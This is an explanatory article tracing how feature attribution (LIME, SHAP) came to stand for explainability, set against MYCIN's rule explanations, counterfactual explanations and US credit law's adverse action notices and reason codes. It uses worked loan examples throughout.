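# How feature attribution became the default meaning of explainability

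## What is feature attribution, and what did explainability cover before it?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a statistical model by giving each input a number that represents how far it pushed the output up or down. Explainability is the broader aim of making clear to people why a model produces its outputs. Between about 2016 and 2021, many companies and much of the research literature came to use "explainability" to mean feature attribution. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call it the field's "predominant" paradigm in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution. Explainability used to cover much more, including programs that could display, on request, the rules behind a diagnosis.

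### One refused loan

A person applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank refuses. The bank's computer received the application as one row of a table, with a column for each fact about the applicant. Data in this form is called tabular data, and each column is a feature. A learning algorithm has already used thousands of rows from past borrowers, who have since repaid or defaulted, to fit a model, which is a mathematical function that takes in a row and returns a number. The number is the model's prediction, in this case an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends only if that probability is 0.70 or higher.

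Say the prediction is 0.58, while the average prediction over past applicants is 0.80. With imaginary figures, a feature attribution accounts for the gap like this:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | £30,000 | −0.12 |
| Late payments | 3 | −0.09 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | −0.05 |
| Age of oldest account | 11 years | +0.04 |
| Total | | −0.22 |

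The low income pulled the score down by 0.12, and the long-standing account pushed it back up a little. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general form. For a model f with d features and an input x, the method returns d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d. In the additive methods, ideally, these satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is the baseline, the reference input against which the method measures each contribution. A set of past records can play the same part, as it does in the table. The choice matters. A bank that compared this applicant only with people it had accepted, whose average might be 0.88, would have −0.30 to share out instead of −0.22, and the same applicant would get different numbers for the same score.

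If a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, each feature's share of the gap is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. Many models do not add in that way. If debt counts against a low earner more than it does against a high earner, part of the gap is due to income and debt jointly, and any method needs a convention for splitting it. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), the two best-known methods, use different conventions.

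The table is a local explanation because it explains one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. Importance scores can also be global, as Haufe and colleagues point out, with one fixed score per feature for everybody. The table is also post-hoc, because the bank computed it after training, for a model not built to be readable.

### The other answers the bank could give

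The table shows which features moved this score away from the baseline, and by how much. It does not show how much more the applicant would have to earn. For that they need a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the application that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been offered a loan if they had earned £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a score p was returned because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that a score p′ would have been returned if those variables had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant.

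The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that would alter the outcome, which Wachter and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy, call the "closest possible world". They often prefer to give several counterfactuals rather than one, because the smallest change may be useless to the person concerned if, for example, it requires their bank account to be five years older.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (2017) argued that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic. Earlier work on explanation had usually tried to describe that logic.

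According to a 2017 paper, "explanation" in the literature typically meant an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm. It added that machine-learning researchers cared mostly about debugging and about approximations that show programmers which features are important. The feature-based sense of the word already existed, but it was not yet the dominant one.

A bank could also explain a prediction by identifying the past loans that most influenced it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) lists this as one of three questions that local methods address, along with which feature mattered most and what smallest change to the input would alter the prediction. In principle, the bank can measure a loan's influence by deleting its record, retraining the model and seeing how far the applicant's score moves. If the most influential records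 turn out to be a dozen defaults from a town where a factory had closed, the bank has a reason to doubt its data that the table of features would not have revealed.

A closely related kind of explanation shows people who resembled the applicant and what happened to them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical loan officer who checks the model's approval of a customer called Alice by looking at similar customers whom the bank also approved.

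A rule gives the conditions under which the model refuses any applicant. For example, a rule might be "refuse if there are three or more late payments, or if debt exceeds 40% of income and income is below £35,000". The software toolkit that Arya and colleagues released includes a method for learning small rules of this form, with a few "and" conditions joined by "or". The bank can learn a rule from old loans and use it as the model. If it instead learns the rule from a complicated model's predictions, the rule is only a surrogate, a simple approximation of that model that may be wrong about a particular applicant.

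The bank would not need a stand-in if its model were interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to read its decision logic directly. Such a model shows how the lender decides every application, including this one. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason, as Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Building a readable model is different from explaining an unreadable one, though the literature often conflates the two. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), review papers had "universally failed" to distinguish them.

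An account of a complicated model's internals would describe what the model computes between the application and the score, which nothing so far has described. Researchers might find, say, that a neural network contains an intermediate quantity that rises only when late payments and heavy debt occur together, as they might after a job loss, and that this quantity drives the refusal. The table of features would show two separate negative numbers. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and Moshkovitz and colleagues list it as one kind of explainability research alongside feature attribution.

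All these answers fit Bhatt and colleagues' loose definition of explainability as any technique that helps users or developers understand why models behave as they do.

### Expert systems and the replay of rules

Rules have the longest history in explainability. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. The best-known example from the 1970s is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infectious diseases. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

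MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could give its identity and checked their conditions. If a fact was missing, it tried other rules that could establish it, or prompted the physician for it. It stored every step, including which rules had failed and why, in a "history tree".

That record made explanation fairly easy. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that revises a 1977 paper, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule it is working on. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree. When the physician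 asks how the program established one of the three facts, it cites another rule and that rule's weight. For the gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied the answer earlier.

Physicians could also ask why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion, for instance why it had ruled out streptococcus. The program then looked for what had prevented it from using the rules that would have identified streptococcus.

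MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's developers, added a command called RULE that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. The project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, describes this history and mentions a later survey of 200 physicians, which found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

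MYCIN printed the rules it had used, so its explanation could hardly differ from the computation. The explanation contained numbers, but they indicated how strongly a rule supported its conclusion and did not divide credit among the inputs.

The replay had limits. MYCIN could cite a rule but not explain why the rule was true, which was a serious gap for students, who did not already know the medicine. Similarly, a loan applicant told "Because you have three late payments" might ask why three late payments should matter, and a program that holds only the rule could not answer. MYCIN also could not follow a dialogue, and its developers found that simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew.

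### What the word meant in 2016 and 2017

According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US defence department's research agency, models learned from data displaced rule-based programs, which were expensive to build and brittle in use. The call offered three strategies for making the new models explainable. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, or training a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" meant experimenting with any finished model as a black box and inferring an approximate model that people can follow. The call's example of model induction was LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. Beyond explaining single decisions, the programme aimed to help users understand a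 system's overall strengths and weaknesses and anticipate how it would behave.

DARPA's list sorted techniques, while Lipton asked what people wanted the techniques for. He concluded that interpretability, the word he used, "is not a monolithic concept", and found five aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness. In the case of the refused loan, different people may have different aims, and an explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others. The bank may want to know whether it can rely on the model for applicants like this one. An economist may ask whether low income causes default or merely accompanies it, and a risk manager may ask whether the model will still work in a recession. The loan officer wants information that helps with a decision, and the applicant may suspect discrimination.

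Lipton illustrates transferability with a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton divided interpretability methods into two groups. The first, transparency, concerns how a model works. It covers whether a person can hold the whole model in mind, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether we understand the training algorithm. The second, post-hoc explanation, tells people something useful about a model without necessarily showing how it works, through text, pictures, similar examples or local explanations. Lipton briefly mentioned LIME under local explanations.

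Lipton was sceptical of easy claims about both linear models and post-hoc explanations. A linear model with thousands of features is no easier to hold in mind than a compact neural network. Its weights can also be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy an audience may produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

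Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition is broad enough to cover all of this because it doesn't require an explanation to consist of scores or take any other particular form.

Their paper also argues that people need an explanation when a problem is incompletely specified, because those who set the task cannot write down everything they care about. For example, a bank may want a fair model for loan approval but find fairness too abstract to encode in full. An explanation then lets someone check what the formal objective left out. Sorting letters by postal code does not require an explanation, since the problem is well studied and people trust the results. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which a bank can often measure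 and allow for.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. In the most demanding test, real users perform the real task. In a simpler one, people receive an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to change. Both a table of attributions and a rule could be tested this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that needs would vary with the task. Someone who wants a justification for one decision, such as the rejected loan in their example, needs a local explanation, which gives the reasons for that decision, while someone looking for bias needs the general pattern.

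Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, started with how people explain things to one another. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. For example, a program might label a picture as a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the foil were an octopus, the eight legs would explain nothing, since octopuses also have eight. *Explainable AI* (2017) describes a practical benefit of this, which is that one can answer a contrastive question by knowing only the difference between the two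 cases, even if many causes remain unknown.

In the loan example, income may well belong in the answer if the applicant is asking why they were refused rather than accepted. But if they are asking why they were refused when a colleague on the same salary was accepted, income is not part of the answer, even though it has the largest number in the table. An attribution's baseline is a foil of sorts, but whoever set up the method chose it, and the applicant may have had another comparison in mind.

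Miller also found that people are selective. They rarely expect the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two causes out of a great many, with predictable biases in the choice. Citing probabilities works less well than citing causes. Explanation is also social, and the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. A short list of factors fits the finding about selection well, but it fits the findings about contrast and conversation less well. MYCIN's repeated WHYs, though crude, come closer on those two. Miller's evidence comes mostly from people explaining things to people, so applying it to credit models is an argument by analogy, though a reasonable one.

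As late as 2019, a taxonomy of explanation methods could still give feature attribution a small place. Arya and colleagues at IBM Research arranged the methods in a decision tree. Its questions include whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, one prediction or the whole model, and whether the user needs a fixed explanation or one that allows follow-up questions. LIME and SHAP share a single branch with counterfactual explanations, for fixed, post-hoc explanations of individual predictions in terms of features. The accompanying toolkit had eight methods, which did not include LIME or SHAP. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the toolkit's web demonstration, which used three different methods to explain one credit-approval model to a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer.

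## Why did credit law already ask for a short list of factors?

American lenders were sending refused applicants short lists of factors decades before LIME and SHAP. Congress gave applicants a right to "specific reasons" in 1976. By then, many large lenders were making decisions by adding up points for each factor, so they had to work out which factors counted as the reasons for a refusal. In 1982 the Federal Reserve Board approved two ways of doing this. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

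### From a ban on sex discrimination to a right to reasons

In the early 1970s, applicants who were refused credit could learn very little about why. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report had to say so and name the bureau, but it did not have to reveal what in the report had counted against the applicant. Leonor Sullivan, a member of the House of Representatives, complained in 1975 that people then went to the bureau, read their records and found nothing adverse in them. Her account and the committees' reports are in a White House file on the bill that became the 1976 law, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976).

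The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but it did not give applicants a right to the reasons for a lender's decision. It followed 1972 hearings on how lenders treated women, particularly married women. The Senate attached it to an unrelated bill on bank deposit insurance, so the House never voted on its details.

When the House took up a broader bill in 1975, Sullivan tried to add a right to written reasons. Her committee split 18 to 18, so the amendment failed. Critics had objected that every "mom and pop" grocery would have to explain in writing why it would not put a customer's Sunday shopping on the tab. The Senate included the right in its version. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept it, required the reasons to be specific, and let very small lenders give them orally.

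President Ford signed the U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) on 23 March. The law extended the ban on credit discrimination to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and it protected people who had used their rights under consumer credit law. A lender now had 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. Anyone who suffered "adverse action", which includes a refusal, a cancelled account or worse terms, was entitled to a statement of "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The lender could either send the reasons automatically or tell people they had 60 days to ask for them. Lenders call the resulting letter an adverse action notice.

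### What the Senate committee hoped reasons would do

The Senate banking committee found that until then, lenders had rarely given even a cursory explanation for a refusal. They had no legal duty to give one, and doing so might embarrass them. The committee wanted lenders to give reasons mainly as a deterrent, since a creditor who might have to explain a refusal would be "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds". A manager who wants to turn down a woman because she is divorced cannot put that in the letter, and must either lend to her or invent a reason. Inventing one is risky, because a court can compare it with how the lender treated other applicants.

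The committee's second aim was to teach refused applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient". Its examples were a short time living in the area, a recent change of job and already overstretched finances. It also expected wider benefits, because better-informed borrowers would make lenders compete harder.

Reasons would also let people correct mistakes. In one of the specimen letters that witnesses had given the committee, the lender refuses an applicant whose income is below its minimum, then asks them to write back if they have other income that was missing from the form. The federal Office of Consumer Affairs made a related point when it urged the President to sign the bill, arguing that people who know why a lender refused them can make better use of their right to inspect their credit file. This was roughly the converse of Sullivan's complaint.

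None of this called for a long explanation, and lenders had argued that even a short one in every case would cost too much. The committee did not expect "long, detailed personal letters". It asked for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies and said that a short checklist would do, so long as it reasonably indicated the grounds. One of the examples it printed, with the warning that they were "not necessarily ideal", offered these reasons for a lender to mark:

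- length of employment
- a lack of credit references
- credit references too new
- time in residence
- income, given the credit limit the applicant wanted
- too many other debts or credit commitments
- other

Some of these entries indicate what was wrong ("too new", "too many"). Others, such as "time in residence", only name a topic.

### Picking reasons out of a total

A loan officer who turns someone down over a recent job change knows the reason. But by the mid-1970s, the larger lenders were increasingly using scorecards, which give points for each factor and add them up. Creditors told the Senate committee that a typical scorecard used eight to twelve characteristics.

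Scorecards sorted people by risk. The committee printed figures from one large retailer for spring 1974. Customers who had scored 180 to 189 were between two and eight months behind on 10.23% of the money they owed. For those who had scored 330 or more, the figure was 2.02%. Some senators still disliked the method because it judged each applicant by the record of similar past applicants. The majority thought a carefully built scorecard was fairer than the impressions of individual loan officers.

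The Federal Reserve Board included scorecards in Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1977), the version that took effect a year after Ford signed the amendments, defined a scoring system as one that judges applicants mainly by assigning points or weights to key attributes, with the points derived by comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants. To qualify as statistically sound, the system had to separate the two groups at a statistically significant rate, and the lender had to check periodically that it still did.

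In a system like this, usually no single factor is responsible for a denial. Suppose the cut-off is 200 and an applicant scores 175. Any factor on which they could have earned more points could be the reason, and the scorecard does not single one out. To rank the factors, the lender has to decide how many points would have been normal for each.

The Board consulted on the problem and addressed it in a 1982 interpretation of Regulation B. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, responsibility for the rules moved to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which republished them in the Federal Register as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). But the Board's text on choosing and wording reasons is still in the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, in 2026.

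Under that text, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. For choosing them, the Board approved two methods by name:

1. Take the applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and find their average points for each factor. The reasons are the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages.
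2. Do the same with the averages of all applicants.

The lender can calculate the averages while developing or using the scorecard. It can also use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either approved method.

The Board didn't fix a number of reasons, but said that more than four were unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary cites no evidence for that figure. Four is a sensible guess about how much people will read, and it fits Miller's later finding that people expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes.

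### One applicant, two different first reasons

An invented scorecard with four factors shows how much depends on the choice of average. The cut-off is 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 85 | 25 |
| Debt | 45 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
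| Time in job | 50 | 47 | −3 | 52 | 2 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 27 | 235 | 60 |

If s_j is the applicant's points for factor j and a_j is the average for that factor, the shortfall is

d_j = a_j − s_j

and the shortfalls add up to the difference between the average total and the applicant's total. This is the additive formula for feature attribution with the signs reversed, and for a scorecard like this one the shortfalls are also, signs aside, the Shapley values that SHAP would compute against the same averages.

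The applicant falls furthest short on length of residence (15 points) when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history (25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both statements are true, and a lender may use either. The results differ because people who barely pass tend to have mediocre payment histories, averaging 70 points against 85 for all applicants, while their time at one address is close to average.

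The disagreement matters most when the lender gives few reasons. A letter with one reason would give this applicant "length of residence" under the first method and "payment history" under the second. A letter with two reasons would list the same pair under both methods, but in a different order. Real scorecards have more factors, so the choice of average can also change which ones are in the top four. Time in job could be a reason for denial under only one of the methods, because the applicant does better on it than the people who barely passed but slightly worse than applicants in general.

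The first method seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, since it compares them with people who narrowly qualified for the loan. The second compares them with both accepted and refused applicants, which may be more useful to someone who wants to know how their finances look overall. The Board did not require lenders to say which comparison they had made, so an applicant given "payment history" as a reason cannot tell which group's payment history was better than theirs.

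The standard for other methods is also loose, because a new method has to give results similar to those of only one of the two approved methods, and those two can disagree about the first reason. In this example, a method that put length of residence first and one that put payment history first could both pass.

The applicant needed 25 more points. Matching the marginal group on residence and payment history would have added them (15 + 10), as would matching the average of all applicants on payment history alone. But the notice does not have to list any points, and even someone who saw the whole table would not know how many more years at the same address would earn 15 points. Wachter and colleagues later proposed giving people this information through counterfactual explanations.

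### "Length of residence" is enough

The Board was stricter about naming the right factor than about other requirements. Its guidance on the sample forms, in Appendix C of Regulation B, gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references and ignores those from finance companies. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who had plenty from finance companies. If the form doesn't list the lender's true reason, the lender must add it, or tick "other" and explain.

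But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people will guess the direction of that factor, but they may not guess it for "age of automobile", another of the Board's examples. A lender must disclose that factor if it was a real reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. An applicant with an old car could reasonably wonder whether the lender treats old cars as a sign of poverty or new ones as a sign of extravagance. The medical program MYCIN could not justify its rules, but it would have printed the rule it used, which the lender does not have to do.

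This fits poorly with the Senate committee's second aim, which was for applicants to learn where *and how* their credit was deficient. The Board let lenders leave out the how. In the Board's defence, the committee had printed "time in residence" as an acceptable entry on a checklist. A scorecard also contains no real explanation for lenders to pass on. It gives few points for a short residence because people with short residences repaid less often in the past, and its developers may never have known why. But the Board could have required lenders to state the direction and size of the shortfall, which a lender using either approved method had already calculated.

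The rule protects the first aim fairly well. The CFPB's commentary requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If an applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the applicant passes it but a loan officer refuses, they must come from what the loan officer reviewed. If the score falls in a borderline range and a loan officer then refuses, they must come from both. Where a lender refuses automatically, for example because of a bankruptcy, it must disclose that particular fact. A lender therefore cannot use the scorecard to hide a decision that a person made on other grounds without breaking this rule as well.

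### Key factors and reason codes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act later added a second list of reasons, this time for credit scores. Lenders often buy a score from an outside company that calculates it from credit bureau records, and for a long time the applicant might never see it. The FACT Act of 2003 amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to require mortgage lenders using such scores to tell customers about them and give reasons for the score. BankersOnline, a trade publication, attributes the change largely to consumers' frustration at "being reduced to a number".

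The law's term for these reasons is key factors, defined as the elements that adversely affected the person's score, listed in order of their effect on it. This is stricter than the requirement to give principal reasons, because the order must also be right. The list may contain up to four factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries, meaning how many times lenders looked up the person's record. The Board had mentioned the figure of four in 1982 as a comment on usefulness, and this related statute made it a legal limit.

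Adverse action notices now also list key factors when the lender used a credit score in its decision. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the model notices so that one letter can satisfy both the credit-opportunity law and the credit-reporting law. The laws differ in scope, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The credit-opportunity law covers businesses as well as consumers, but only when they apply for credit. The credit-reporting law covers only consumers, but it also applies when an employer or insurer turns someone down.

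The CFPB does not accept the list of key factors as a substitute for the specific reasons a lender must give. Suppose a bank buys a score and then applies its own test of income. The key factors might be high card balances and a late payment, which lowered the score but left it good enough for the bank. The bank refused because the applicant earns too little for the loan. A letter that gave only the key factors would lead the applicant to pay down their cards, which would leave them just as ineligible as before. It is also not enough to tell the applicant that the bank used a credit report. If the bank refused because the report showed missed payments, it has to name the missed payments.

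In practice the industry handles both lists with reason codes. A reason code is a standard short phrase for one factor that lowered a score, much like a numbered line of the 1976 checklist. The company that calculates the score sends the codes with it, and the lender's software turns them into sentences in the letter. This is cheap and consistent, and it lets a clerk who has never seen the scorecard send a lawful notice. But someone has to write the phrases in advance, so an explanation can contain only what is on the list. The format suits single factors better than combinations of factors or statements of what the applicant could change.

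### What the law left to other checks

The reasons given for a refusal were never meant to be the only means of enforcing the law against discrimination. A notice can accurately name "length of residence" without revealing that the scorecard works against a group whose members have moved more often. Detecting this requires evidence of how the scorecard treats people in general, which a list of reasons for one refusal doesn't provide.

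Congress provided ways to challenge a lender's practices that did not depend on the short list of factors. The Senate committee expected courts to consider the effects of those practices as well as the lender's motives, and it cited *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on employment tests that disadvantaged black workers. The 1976 amendments made clear that the Act does not stop people who sue from obtaining a lender's credit-granting standards through the usual court procedures. If the lender used credit scoring, those standards could include the scorecard itself. The amendments also gave the Attorney General power to sue over a pattern of violations. The Board's requirements for a statistically sound system addressed whether a scorecard had any predictive value.

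The applicant received up to about four phrases naming factors in the decision, and a court could demand the full table of points. A lender using a scorecard could easily meet the court's demand, because the complete model fitted on a sheet of paper and anyone who could add could check a decision against it.

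## How do LIME and SHAP turn any model into a list of scores?

A lender using a scorecard can read an applicant's points for each factor straight off the sheet, but a neural network or the sum of a thousand decision trees has no such points to read. LIME and SHAP produce a score for each factor by changing parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes, so in their general form they need only the ability to run the model. They weight the altered inputs differently, so they produce different scores.

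### LIME fits a small model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people decide whether to trust a model. The method was meant to work on any classifier, including kinds not yet invented. A complicated model may have no short description that holds for every input, so LIME describes it only near one input, where a weighted sum may approximate it well enough, as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve.

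LIME begins by rewriting the input in terms a person can follow. A text becomes a list of words, each present or absent. For a photograph, a standard algorithm groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches, or super-pixels, which LIME can leave alone or grey out. The model itself may work with something quite different, such as three colour values for every pixel. LIME then takes four steps:

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of the input, deleting a random selection of words or greying out a random selection of patches in each.
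2. It runs the model on every copy and stores the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is largest for the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few words or patches to the stored outputs, with errors on the heavily weighted copies counting most.

The coefficients in that sum are the scores. In symbols, if f is the model, x the input and g a candidate for the simple model, LIME looks for

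ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums for G and a weighted squared error for L:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty Ω is infinite for any sum with more than K terms, which rules such sums out. Checking every possible set of K terms would take too long, so LIME first picks K terms with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by minimising the weighted squared error.

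LIME's user has to choose K, D, σ and the number of copies. With 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

To test whether the scores reflected the model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers on book and DVD reviews, restricted so that each prediction depended on at most ten words. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them. They also described cases in which the method must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, so a list of patches cannot explain the label. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will approximate it well, though the user can measure how poor the fit is.

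### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice the problem. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression to the outputs of an early layer of the Inception neural network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise.

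The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that led to each answer, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

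| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from a second look. But a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and it is easy to believe that a picture of a wolf with everything greyed out except the snow would reveal the flaw. The flaw also suited the method, because snow occupies particular patches of a photograph and LIME displays patches.

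A second experiment used a classifier with a more realistic flaw. It sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. Another version, trained after many misleading words were removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages. LIME's explanations showed that this classifier relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Online recruits with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the better classifier after reading LIME's explanations of a few messages. They also did well with a cruder method that deleted influential words one after another, but they did better with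 LIME.

In both experiments, the people reading the scores were judging a model and could reject it if the explanation was bad. A borrower who is refused a loan has to live with the model's answer. The experiments provide good evidence that scores help with debugging, but little evidence about whether they help that borrower.

### Dividing a total among players

SHAP takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley considered how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Suppose we know what every subset of the players, or coalition, would earn without the others. Under Shapley's rule, the players join one at a time, and each player's share is the average amount they add to the earnings over every possible order of joining.

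Write N for the set of n players and v(S) for what coalition S earns. Player i's Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what player i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four axioms that together single out this rule:

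- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the whole total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players play two games and pool the winnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

Shapley's own list was shorter because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out, his efficiency axiom also covered players who add nothing.

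For a model, the features are the players and the output is what they produce. Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability of repayment, and an applicant has late payments (feature A) and heavy debts (feature B). The model gives these outputs:

| Features known | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.15 |

Adding A first moves the output from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Adding A after B moves the output from 0.45 to 0.15, a change of −0.30. A's score is the average of the two changes, −0.20. B changes the output by −0.05 when added first and by −0.25 when added second, so its score is −0.15. The two scores sum to −0.35, the full change from 0.50 to 0.15.

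Taken separately, A costs the applicant 0.10 and B costs 0.05. If the two effects simply added up, the output would be 0.35. It is 0.15, so late payments and heavy debts do a further 0.20 of damage in combination. This is the interaction:

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) = 0.15 − 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.50 = −0.20

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two features. A's score is its separate effect of −0.10 plus −0.10 from the interaction, or −0.20. B's is −0.05 plus −0.10, or −0.15. Someone who sees only the two final scores cannot tell how much of each came from the interaction.

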